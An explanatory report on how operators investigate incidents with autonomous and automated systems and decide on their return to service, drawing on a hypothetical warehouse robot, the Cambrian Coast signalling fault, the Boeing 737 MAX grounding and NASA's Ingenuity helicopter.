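# Post-incident reporting and return-to-service decisions for autonomous systems

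## From incident to return to service: the steps and the terms

Post-incident reporting means finding out why a system failed and recording the cause for others. Return to service is the decision to let a withdrawn or restricted system operate again, with or without conditions. Both are long-established practices in aviation and on the railways. Operators now apply them to autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that act without a person directing each move, such as robotaxis, automatic control functions in aircraft, chatbots and software agents. An incident is an event in which such a system causes harm or behaves in a way its operator did not intend and could not accept. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

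*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) dates the first national agency for air accidents to 1915. It organises any investigation around three questions: what happened, why it happened, and what must change to keep it from happening again. An operator with an idle fleet must also decide how much it needs to know before running the machines again. Major public investigations take months or years, and the operator often has to decide sooner.

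### One dented shelf, from start to finish

In a hypothetical warehouse, twenty identical robots carry bins between shelves. One night, a robot turns into an aisle and hits a steel upright. Boxes fall, but none land on anyone.

The robot's bumper switch trips, the motors cut out and an alarm alerts the night supervisor. Incidents are rarely detected so quickly. A lighter knock might have left only a dent, found in the morning after the robot had driven for hours more. On 20 October 2017, trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales ran without seven temporary speed limits because a signalling computer had restarted the night before and failed to reload them. The signallers' screen showed every limit in force. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how three trains went through before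 the driver of a fourth reported a fault on the cab display. The fourth train had taken a 30 km/h stretch at about 80 km/h. The limits protected people using level crossings. No accident followed, so the event was a near miss.

Back in the warehouse, the supervisor takes the robot out of use. The other nineteen robots run the same software and may fail in the same way, so the operator sets an interim restriction, which is a limit on where, when or how a system may run while people diagnose or repair its fault. The robots may not exceed walking pace or drive in the narrow aisles.

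Before anybody restarts the robot, an engineer copies its logs, because recorders have finite memory and write new data over old. Winfield and colleagues report that an aircraft's flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) drafts an open standard for a similar recorder in robots. On the Cambrian line, the staff restoring the service deleted the speed-limit database and let new entries overwrite the event logs, because neither the railway nor the supplier had told them what to save. Without that data, the supplier had to build a replica of the signalling system in a French laboratory and reverse-engineer part of the software. Even then, RAIB could identify a corrupted database only as the probable cause.

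In the warehouse, the logs survive and diagnosis takes four days. Ten days before the collision, the operator installed an update that treats any laser reading within 20 centimetres of a shelf's mapped position as noise, because loose plastic wrap on the shelves kept causing needless stops. On the afternoon of the collision, a worker pulled one shelf 15 centimetres into the aisle to clean behind it. The laser detected the shelf's upright, but the new filter discarded the reading.

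A remedy is the change meant to remove the fault. The quickest remedy here is a rollback, which replaces the faulty software version with an earlier one, but it would also bring back the needless stops. The engineers instead rewrite the filter so that it discards only readings that flutter the way loose wrap does. The next step is validation, which means collecting evidence that the remedy works and has broken nothing else. The engineers run the recording from that night through the new version, drive loaded robots at shelves pushed out of line, and repeat every older test. For self-driving vehicles, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds an assessment of what the incident means for safety, performance and legal compliance before the retesting.

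The robots return to service in a staged re-release. They do a small share of the work at first and more as evidence comes in. Two robots work in one aisle for a week, then ten robots work, then all twenty.

Follow-up monitoring takes longer than most operators would like. Twenty robots working 20 hours a day drove about 4,000 hours on the faulty filter before one of them hit a shelf. If that was the true rate and the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no strike in the next t hours is e^(−t/4,000). For a full day of fleet driving (400 hours), that chance is 0.90, so a clean first day is almost no evidence that the repair worked. The chance falls to 0.05 only after about 12,000 clean hours, a month of full running. Two robots in one aisle for a week drive only 280 hours, so the staged start limits the damage if the repair has failed but cannot show that it succeeded. Tests that recreate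 the trigger, such as the displaced shelves, provide far more evidence per hour. These calculations require a count of hours driven as well as collisions, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) finds that AI incident registries don't record the hours, so their narratives can be used to classify what went wrong but not to estimate how often.

### How investigators find the cause

Diagnosis starts with a timeline. In the US Department of Energy (DOE) standard *Causal Analysis* (2024), events run from left to right in rectangles, conditions sit in ovals above the events they affected, and dashed outlines mark anything the investigators assume but have not confirmed. DOE advises starting the chart at once, while most of it is blank, because the blanks show investigators what evidence to look for. In the warehouse incident, the timeline shows the laser registering the upright at 21:04:11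 and the bumper tripping at 21:04:12, without the brake command that should appear between them.

Replay lets the engineers examine that missing second. Many robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which sensors, planning software and motors exchange messages on named channels. Its recording tool, rosbag, writes these messages to a file. On playback, it sends them out again in time order, as *Distributed Simulation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2017) explains. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) lists logging and playback among the most used techniques for testing such robots. When the engineers replay the recording from that night, the installed version drops the reading again, while the previous version orders the brakes on. The recording is no use after that point, because it holds what the sensors picked up while the robot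 kept going. To learn whether a braking robot would have stopped in time, the engineers need a simulator or a test in a real aisle.

If the update bundled 64 separate changes, the engineers can find the faulty one by bisection. They test the version in the middle of the series. If it drops the reading, the fault came in at or before that point; otherwise, it came in later. Each test halves the number of remaining candidates, so 64 changes take six tests and n changes take about log₂ n. Because a single test can take substantial resources on a large system, *BISCEPTER* (2026) proposes an alternative to splitting the series in the middle. In its dataset of 8,172 bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database, fault-introducing changes are unevenly spread, so the method splits the series where the fault is estimated to be equally likely to lie on either side.

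Bisection works only if an earlier version was free of the fault. The Cambrian fault dated from the software's original development, so there was no good version to go back to. In DOE's change analysis, investigators apply the same kind of comparison beyond code. They compare the incident with a trouble-free day, looking for differences in what happened, when, where, how and who was involved. In the warehouse, this is how they find the moved shelf.

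A fault tree works downward from an unwanted event to its possible causes. For the robot to strike the upright, its path had to cross the upright and it had to fail to stop, so an AND joins these two conditions. It could have failed to stop because the laser missed the upright, the software dropped the reading or the brakes failed. Any of these is enough, so an OR joins them. Investigators then cross out the branches that the logs contradict. Designers use the same trees to estimate risk, multiplying the probabilities under an AND, which is valid only if the branches are independent. On the Cambrian line, trains could run without their speed limits only if the upload failed and the signallers missed the failure on their screen. These branches were not independent, because one software process handled both the upload and the data for the screen. When it stopped, the trains lost the limits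 but the screen still showed them.

Reproducing a fault in the laboratory does not prove that it is the one that occurred. In *Investigating Software Failures*, Brown (2021), writing as an RAIB inspector, requires a suspected failure to fit the conditions in the logged data, match users' descriptions, and leave the same trace in the logs. Laboratory tests must also use the correct software version. More than one possible failure may meet these criteria, and how many do depends on how much evidence survived.

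### Why "operator error" and "software bug" seldom end an inquiry

In why-because analysis, the method Winfield and colleagues adopt, investigators check whether the incident would have happened without each suspected cause. The collision would not have happened without the new filter, but it also would not have happened if the shelf had been in its proper place. Under DOE's definition, correcting a root cause would prevent similar incidents as well as this one. Moving the shelf back protects only that shelf, while fixing the filter also protects other shelves that get moved. The filter is therefore a root cause, an underlying fault without which the incident would not have happened. The moved shelf is a contributing factor, a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but was not enough to produce it. The earlier software had always stopped for displaced shelves. Many incidents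 have several root causes, and another one here is a release test in which every shelf stood exactly where the map had it.

A finding such as "worker moved shelf" identifies only the action that triggered the incident. DOE acknowledges that human actions, mostly mistakes, trigger most incidents, but it tells analysts to also examine the working conditions that made the mistake more likely and the safeguards that failed to catch it. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, explains that causes left in place go on producing similar mishaps. Winfield and colleagues describe an invented accident in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot raises no alarm. She had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would have made no difference because it sent its signal through the same home hub as the robot, and the hub's connection had failed. When the US National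 Transportation Safety Board investigated the 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, it looked beyond the person at the wheel. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) reports that the contributing factors it identified included inadequate risk assessment, inadequate oversight and weak measures against complacency in people who supervise automation.

Blaming a "software bug" ends an inquiry just as early. RAIB listed six causal factors on the Cambrian line, starting with the stopped process. The software requirements were too loose, the hazard analysis missed this failure mode, and the tests did not cover it. Simon French, RAIB's chief inspector, observed that digital systems seldom break down and that their dangerous failures tend to come from their design or implementation.

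### Who writes the report, and what for

A statutory notice is a report that the law requires an operator or manufacturer to send to a regulator, often by a deadline. In US vehicle law, the notice of a safety defect and its remedy is called a recall. For software, the remedy is usually an update. A 2023 recall covered 2,031,220 Tesla vehicles because, as *Silent Failures in Physical AI* records, the controls on the Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to prevent misuse. A notice establishes that something happened and who must act. If the deadline is short, the operator or manufacturer may send it before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

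A post-mortem is the operator's own account of the incident, its causes and the changes made. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how Google runs its services, lists events that call for one, including any loss of data and any release that an on-call engineer has to roll back. Google keeps blame out of post-mortems because people who fear punishment hide problems. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root-cause analysis goes deep enough. The people who write a post-mortem know the system best, but they work for the organisation whose decisions they are judging, and that organisation chooses what to publish.

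An operator that wants more credibility can commission an outside inquiry, typically from a law firm or an engineering consultancy. The investigators had no part in the incident, but the operator pays them, sets their questions and usually controls how much of their findings the public sees.

A state body such as RAIB or the National Transportation Safety Board carries out an independent public investigation. Its purpose is prevention, and RAIB states in its preface that using the report to assign blame or liability is inappropriate. RAIB also defines a "probable" factor as highly likely and a "possible" factor as one with some supporting evidence but much uncertainty. Winfield and colleagues note that national investigators can examine regulators and the dealings between companies, while an in-house team sees only one organisation. Public investigations take time. RAIB published its findings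 26 months after the Cambrian incident, whereas normal working on the line had resumed within six hours of the driver's report.

### The four decisions and the argument behind them

An operator can return a system to service unchanged, repaired, or restricted, or can retire it. Returning it unchanged is sound if the evidence shows that the system was not at fault, for example if a forklift pushed the shelf into a parked robot. Returning it repaired requires a known cause and evidence that the repair removes that cause. Restricting it makes sense when the operator has no repair yet, or doubts the one it has, but can name conditions under which the fault does no harm. If neither repair nor restriction would produce a system worth running, the remaining option is to retire it.

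The Cambrian line returned to service under restrictions. Staff typed the speed limits in by hand, and a test train ran through slowly while its driver confirmed them on the cab display. This was good evidence that the limits were loaded, but it didn't show why they had gone missing. A new instruction soon required the same procedure after every automatic restart. Later, a second reset and an independent check of a data log replaced that procedure, and maintenance staff added a daily check. In March 2019 the supplier removed the cause of that type of restart. The Office of Rail and Road, which regulates rail safety, recorded RAIB's recommendation on preserving data as implemented (ORR, 2021). More than six years after the incident, the regulator closed the recommendation for a technical fix (Stewart, 2024).

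Safety engineers base such decisions on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) treats the more familiar "safety case" as an assurance case whose subject is safety. The warehouse might argue that its robots do not strike shelving because the laser detects every upright, the software brakes for whatever the laser detects, and the brakes stop a loaded robot in time. It would support each claim with evidence, such as 500 test runs for the braking software.

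The collision refutes the claim about the software. The 500 runs took place with every shelf in line with the map, so they support a narrower claim than the one they were meant to support. A patch alone does not fix this. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, point out that changing a system can itself invalidate evidence or argument, and the 500 runs tested software that the robots no longer use. The claim that the robots stop for people has also lost its support, although no robot has touched anyone, because a person standing flat against a shelf falls within the filter's 20 centimetres. To return the fleet to service, the operator needs an argument that covers displaced shelves and people beside them, fresh tests of the repaired version, and an explanation of why the old tests missed the fault.

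Engineers can also tie the argument to live data, so that they can find problems in it before a machine fails. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a scheme in which a claim is tied to a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a limit, and a breach of that limit refutes the claim. The paper's own method instead adjusts confidence in the claim by degrees. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) connects such measurements to changes in the argument. In the warehouse, a count of late braking near shelves might have led engineers to the filter before any collision.

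An assurance case is only as good as the search for hazards behind it, and Brown warns that commercial interest can bias the people who write it toward justifying a product. Much of the Cambrian safety case came from an unfinished project for a French high-speed line. The French system was then changed to store its speed limits in memory that survives a restart, which removed the weakness even though no one had noticed it. The supplier saw no need to make the same change in Wales because the signallers were checking the screen.

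## The Boeing 737 MAX: a grounding and its conditions for return

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic function pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor gave a false reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft designs, let the fleet keep flying after the first crash and grounded it after the second. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, on conditions it had published for public comment three months earlier.

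The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was an automatic function in a piloted aircraft, not an autonomous machine. It moved one control surface in a narrow set of conditions, and the pilots could override it or switch it off. That limits what we can learn from the case about robotaxis or software agents. Boeing relied on the crew as the backup, and retraining crews was part of the remedy, but many autonomous systems have no human backup. MCAS also followed fixed rules, so engineers could trace its behavior from sensor to motor, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network.

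### How one bad sensor moved the tail

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737 model, mounted higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020) explains that near a stall or in a hard turn, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended downward and the pilot had to pull harder. It activated only in manual flight, with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) above a threshold.

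Two vanes, one on each side of the fuselage, measure this angle, but the original MCAS used the reading from only one. If that reading was falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees, so a full command took about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command started from the stabilizer's current position, so after several commands the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves. The crew could still stop MCAS with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's motor, but then had to move the stabilizer by turning a trim wheel by hand.

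Boeing had not analysed repeated false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic stabilizer control, as a separate danger. In December 2018, it told the FAA that during development it had judged repeated false activation "no worse than" a single one, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. In a hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), John Cox, an airline captain and accident investigator, said he understood that Boeing's safety analysis covered an early version that moved the stabilizer 0.6 degrees per activation, and that Boeing did not repeat the analysis after raising the figure to 2.4 degrees.

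Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement angle-of-attack sensor, and they could not establish that mechanics had tested it properly after fitting it. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, a near miss in which the crew used the cutout switches and flew on to their destination. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work out the failure and handle it, even though the crew of flight 610 had just failed to do so.

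### The forecast of 15 crashes

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to aircraft operators. It required crews to use a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved by itself. FlightGlobal reported that the order did not mention MCAS. The order was weaker than an interim restriction because the aircraft kept flying the same routes with the same software. The FAA meant it to last until Boeing had redesigned MCAS. A Boeing official told a pilots' union that month that the redesign might take about six weeks.

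The FAA also calculated the risk of leaving the design as it was. According to the National Academies' *Overview of TARAM*, the agency uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to put a number on the danger when a safety problem appears in a fleet already in service. The FAA's *TARAM Handbook* sets out the factors: how often the fault occurs, the conditional probability that it ends in an accident, the number of people exposed, and the fatal injury ratio, which relates deaths to the number of people on board. For MCAS, the calculation comes down to two lines:

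- expected crashes = false activations × chance that the crew fails to respond properly
- expected deaths = expected crashes × people on board × fatal injury ratio

The FAA's analysis, dated 3 December 2018, predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to handle a false activation, and that five bystanders would die for every 100 people killed on board, making total deaths 1.05 times those on board. The FAA put the total at more than 2,900 deaths. These figures imply that it expected about 180 people on each aircraft (2,900 ÷ 15.4 ÷ 1.05) and, if only the crew could prevent a false activation from causing a crash, about 1,540 false activations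 (15.4 ÷ 0.01).

Sources differ on the period the forecast covers. Marco News gives about 45 years and the committee gives 30, or about one crash every two years. But the FAA was deciding about a much shorter period, because it expected a fix by July 2019. On the 30-year figure, 15.4 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years is one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in the fleet by March 2019 would fly about 226 aircraft-years in the seven months from December to July. The chance of a crash before the fix was therefore about one in 40. That is not a small chance of losing an airliner, but it may explain how the FAA could forecast 15 crashes and still let the aircraft fly.

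The result also depended almost entirely on the assumption about crews. If one crew in ten failed, the same calculation would give about one chance in five of a crash before July. If half failed, it would predict more than one crash. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the FAA expected the 99 crews in 100 that succeeded to react within 10 seconds. But one of the two crews that had met the fault by then had lost the aircraft. Neither crew had seen the directive, so some improvement was plausible, but nothing showed that the directive would reduce failures to one in 100.

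Boeing had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise and react to such a failure in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but it told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. The real event was also likely to be harder than a simulator session. Cox described about seven failures at once as the aircraft left the ground, including the stick shaker, a loud device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

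The weakness went beyond this analysis. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the method lacked data for its conditional probabilities. Here, the assumption about crews supplied that kind of input.

FAA staff presented their analysis to the review board of the agency's Seattle certification office on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February, with a Boeing safety engineer observing. On 13 February 2019, the office's manager and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX signed a schedule for the fix. In written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives, the FAA argued that TARAM was only one of its tools, that it had issued the directive before the analysis was complete, and that work on the permanent design change had already begun. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator after both crashes, told Congress that the forecast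 had shown an "unacceptable level of risk". Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. These replies explain why the FAA ordered a redesign, but not why passengers could safely fly while Boeing worked on it.

### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the crew recognised that they needed the procedure in the directive but could not carry it out successfully. They used the cutout switches while the stabilizer was still badly out of position. They did not know that the automatic throttle had disconnected, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not control its pitch. Endsley faulted the directive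 for leaving out MCAS, requiring no training, and listing symptoms that were not specific to this failure.

The FAA waited for evidence linking the two crashes before grounding the fleet on 13 March, although it had known since November that the design needed changing. It received satellite tracking data on 11 March and analysed it into the early hours of 13 March. Wreckage showed that day that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could operate, and the tracking data resembled the Lion Air recording. An additional TARAM analysis, completed on 12 March, also supported the decision.

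*Statement of Michael Stumo* (Stumo, 2020) put the families' case to the US Senate. Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, accepted that people could argue about what Boeing and the FAA should have known before the Lion Air crash, but saw "no excuse" after it. The FAA answered that it had followed its technical experts in Seattle after the first crash and grounded the fleet when more data arrived.

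### What had to change before the aircraft flew again

The FAA set the conditions for return through a public process. It proposed a directive on 6 August 2020, considered the comments and issued the final version on 18 November, according to its notice on the grounding order (FAA, 2020). The final version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2020), replaced the emergency directive of 2018. After the FAA lifted the grounding order, each owner still had to complete the required work before an aircraft could carry passengers, and US airline pilots had to complete new training.

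The new software compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The limit has to allow for normal differences between the two sides of the fuselage but still catch a false reading. When the readings agree within that limit, the software uses the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result, which reduces the effect of a single oscillating sensor. If the electronics detect that one sensor has failed, MCAS continues to operate using the other.

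MCAS now activates only once per high angle-of-attack event. Releasing the trim switch no longer resets it, and it cannot activate again until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold. A pilot can still interrupt a command, and MCAS may continue it afterwards, but the total stabilizer movement cannot exceed that of a single command, which is at most 2.5 degrees.

The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer. It compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated, and if the difference reaches a limit, it shuts MCAS off while the crew can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The FAA does not expect MCAS to reach this limit, because the other two changes should prevent repeated commands, but the limit protects the aircraft if those changes fail.

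**A check between the flight computers.** Boeing and the FAA reviewed the whole stabilizer system and found a very unlikely computer fault that could also move the stabilizer and would require a quick response from the pilots. The fault had played no part in either crash. Boeing added a monitor through which each of the two flight control computers compares the other's commands with its own calculation and blocks them if they disagree for a total of one second. The FAA also stopped allowing airlines to dispatch a MAX with only one of these computers working. During a test flight of the new software, a warning light came on because the two computers were using slightly different input data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

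The same review found that some stabilizer wires ran closer together than a 2007 standard allowed, and a short circuit could create a hazard. Boeing rerouted the wiring in 12 areas. Neither accident investigation had identified this fault.

A message warning pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional gauge. The revised display software shows the message on every MAX when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

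Boeing revised or added eight procedures in the flight manual, and the FAA required ground and simulator training. In the simulator, pilots had to recover from a stall with MCAS operating, trim the aircraft by hand after a stabilizer runaway, and deal with a false angle-of-attack reading at take-off. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had proposed in January 2019, after the first crash, that pilots moving from the older 737 need only read about MCAS. Boeing recommended simulator training a year later. An FAA training board had concluded that an early version of the new software required no flight training, but it marked that finding as provisional and repeated the evaluation when the software changed.

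Before an aircraft could return to service, mechanics had to install the new software and verify the installation. They also had to set each angle-of-attack vane to known positions with a fixture and confirm that its readings were accurate. This directly tested for the kind of error found on the Lion Air aircraft. Each aircraft then made an operational readiness flight. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), FAA staff, not Boeing, also had to inspect each newly built aircraft in person and issue its airworthiness certificate.

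Together, these conditions addressed more than the cause of the two crashes. Boeing first concentrated on how MCAS activated and reset. Later work examined more broadly whether any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system would make safety depend on a fast crew response. If the FAA had accepted a patch in the six weeks Boeing first suggested, the computer fault and the wiring problem might well have stayed in the fleet.

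### Who checked the repair

The FAA assigned more than 40 staff to the review and spent more than 60,000 hours on it. Unlike in the original certification, it did not delegate approvals to Boeing employees. An independent Technical Advisory Board examined the redesign. Its members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a government transport research centre and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original MAX. Before the aircraft returned to service, the board closed 11 action items, one of which required Boeing to find the root cause of an error in its fault tree. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the training jointly with the FAA, but each authority decided for itself whether to let the aircraft fly.

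Even so, most of the evidence came from the manufacturer. The FAA states that, unless otherwise noted, Boeing developed all the data and carried out all the analysis and tests in the review. FAA staff analysed more than 4,000 hours of company flight and simulator testing and performed about 50 hours of their own. The agency replies that its rules assign this work to the applicant, that it made every compliance finding itself, and that it could repeat any test. These safeguards are a reasonable defence against Boeing misjudging its own results, but they offer less protection if Boeing does not disclose a test, as happened with the 2012 simulator session.

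The trials with airline pilots were also small. Four two-pilot crews flew at least four of seven failure scenarios. Even a perfect performance by all four crews would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly one crew in two. The 2018 decision rested on an assumption of one failure in 100, which trials this small could not have justified. The trials were more useful in 2020 because the redesigned software no longer required pilots to act within seconds. They could reveal confusing alerts or an unmanageable workload, and did not need to show that crews almost never make mistakes.

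Foreign regulators disagreed with the FAA over the stick shaker, which could still rattle throughout a flight after a false reading. Some wanted the checklist to let pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tested the idea in 42 simulator cases. Pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, one had to leave his seat, and pulling the wrong breaker created new hazards. The FAA rejected the procedure for its own checklist but accepted that other countries might adopt different procedures.

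Some of the evidence behind the 2018 forecast remained undisclosed. The FAA declined to discuss its data inputs with the National Academies committee that reviewed TARAM. A victim's relative quoted in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* welcomed the committee's recommendations but accused the agency of continuing to "stonewall". In its reply, the FAA thanked the committee for its time and expertise. The accident record was also incomplete when the FAA lifted the grounding. Indonesia had published its final report, but Ethiopia's investigation was still open, and the FAA had only its preliminary and interim findings.

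### The record since November 2020

Boeing planned to monitor every MAX flight from a 24-hour control room, according to people quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020). Seven months after the return, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021) added compulsory maintenance tasks for certain MAX aircraft.

In the first five years after the grounding ended, no MAX crashed because of MCAS, which is meaningful evidence that the repair worked. Regulators certified the aircraft in March 2017, two years before the grounding, so the fleet of 387 had flown at most 774 aircraft-years, with two crashes. At that rate, 387 aircraft would have had about five more crashes in five years, and the fleet has grown since. Two crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but this estimate is 24 times the rate in the FAA's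 2018 forecast.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The design changes of November 2020 could not have prevented that kind of fault. The FAA grounded similar aircraft for inspection. Edward Pierson, a former manager at Boeing's 737 factory, had told Congress in December 2019 about late parts, tired staff and work done out of sequence there.

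## NASA's Ingenuity helicopter: diagnosing a robot nobody could inspect

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Ingenuity, a 1.8-kilogram helicopter, to make up to five experimental flights on Mars over 30 days in 2021. It made 72 in almost three years, without "a single opportunity for in-person inspection or servicing", according to The Space Review. Its engineers could not check its sensors by hand, as mechanics had to do before a grounded 737 MAX could carry passengers again. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the helicopter carried out each flight plan on its own. When something went wrong, the engineers had only photographs and telemetry to work from, the telemetry being measurements that Ingenuity sent to the Perseverance rover for relay to Earth.

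### A fault that kept the helicopter on the ground

On 9 April 2021, shortly before its planned first flight, Ingenuity was due to spin its rotors at full speed. A watchdog timer, which protects a computer by halting it when it misses a deadline, ended the test as the flight computer tried to switch from pre-flight to flight mode, according to NASA's *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14* (2021). The flight controllers had missed the watchdog's timing limits during the switch, and the rotors could not reach flying speed without it. The helicopter was undamaged.

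Spaceflight Now's *Mars helicopter needs a software update before attempting first flight* reported that the team first decided to modify the flight software and reinstall it. The change would alter how the two flight controllers started up. A NASA statement reprinted in Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Ingenuity's Flight Will Be Rescheduled* called this approach the "most robust path forward". The engineers were also working on a second solution that left the software unchanged and added a few commands to the sequence sent from Earth, which slightly changed the timing of the switch. They tested this solution on Earth and on Ingenuity. On 16 April, NASA's *Working the Challenge* (2021) reported that the helicopter had completed the full-speed spin.

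In NASA's *Why We Choose to Try Our First Helicopter Flight on Monday* (2021), project manager MiMi Aung explained why the team chose to add extra commands rather than install new software. The commands would work about 85% of the time. If they failed, the helicopter would stay safely on the ground and the team could try again. Installing the new software would mean replacing code that had run stably for nearly two years, then repeating the rotor tests. The team sent the new software to Perseverance as a backup.

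With a 15% chance of failure per attempt, and if attempts were independent, two failures in a row had a probability of about 2% (0.15²), but at least one failure in five planned flights had a probability of about 56% (1 − 0.85⁵). The first flight succeeded on 19 April. Ten days later, Ingenuity failed to enter flight mode for its fourth flight. NASA's *Mars Helicopter's Flight Four Rescheduled* (2021) described the delay as consistent with the 15% estimate and scheduled another attempt for the next day.

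With more flights ahead, the team installed a permanent software fix in June. NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021) describes a slow spin test at 50 revolutions a minute, followed by Flight 8, which the team took as confirmation that the update worked. One successful flight was weak evidence, because the old workaround would have worked on any single attempt 85% of the time. At that rate, it would take a run of 19 straight successes before the odds of such a run fell below 5%. Knowing which timing limits the controllers were breaking gave the engineers a better reason for confidence.

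### The lost frame on Flight 6

Between those two repairs, on 22 May 2021, Ingenuity nearly lost control in the air. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, explained the incident in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. The helicopter's navigation software estimates position, velocity and tilt by adding up acceleration and rotation readings from an inertial measurement unit. Small errors accumulate, so a downward-facing camera takes 30 pictures of the ground each second to correct them. For each picture, the software reads the timestamp, predicts where rocks and ripples from earlier pictures should appear at that moment, and compares the prediction with the picture. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) identifies the algorithm as an extended Kalman filter, which weights predictions and measurements by how uncertain each is.

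About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in image delivery lost one picture, and every later picture arrived with the wrong timestamp. If the software was pairing pictures with timestamps in order, one missing picture would shift every later pair by a thirtieth of a second. At the planned speed of 4 metres a second, the helicopter covers about 13 centimetres in that time. The software wrongly treated such mismatches as errors in its estimate of the helicopter's motion and kept correcting for them. Ingenuity swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, but landed safely within about 5 metres of its target.

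Grip credited two design decisions. The control system had enough margin to tolerate timing errors, and the software ignored the camera during the last part of the descent, so the oscillation stopped before touchdown.

The team suspected the other camera, which took 13-megapixel colour photographs. Capturing one put a heavy load on the processor and might occasionally cause it to drop a navigation picture. The team therefore took no colour photographs on flights 7 and 8, an interim restriction that would do little harm if the suspicion was wrong. Two flights without the problem could not confirm the hypothesis, though, because the first five had also been free of it.

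The planned update would detect and correct out-of-sync timestamps and allow colour photography again. It reduced the harm from dropped pictures but did not guarantee that none would be dropped. On 22 July 2023, Flight 53 lost more pictures than the update could handle, and an automatic contingency program landed the helicopter early. NASA said the update had worked well for the previous 46 flights, but that count includes Flights 7 and 8, which flew before the update.

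Ingenuity flew again on 3 August, before the team fully understood the early landing. This short hop was meant to help explain the early landing, according to JPL's *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023). The hop ended safely. The release says Flight 6 had dropped multiple pictures, whereas Grip's 2021 account says it dropped one.

### A dead sensor and a patch written in advance

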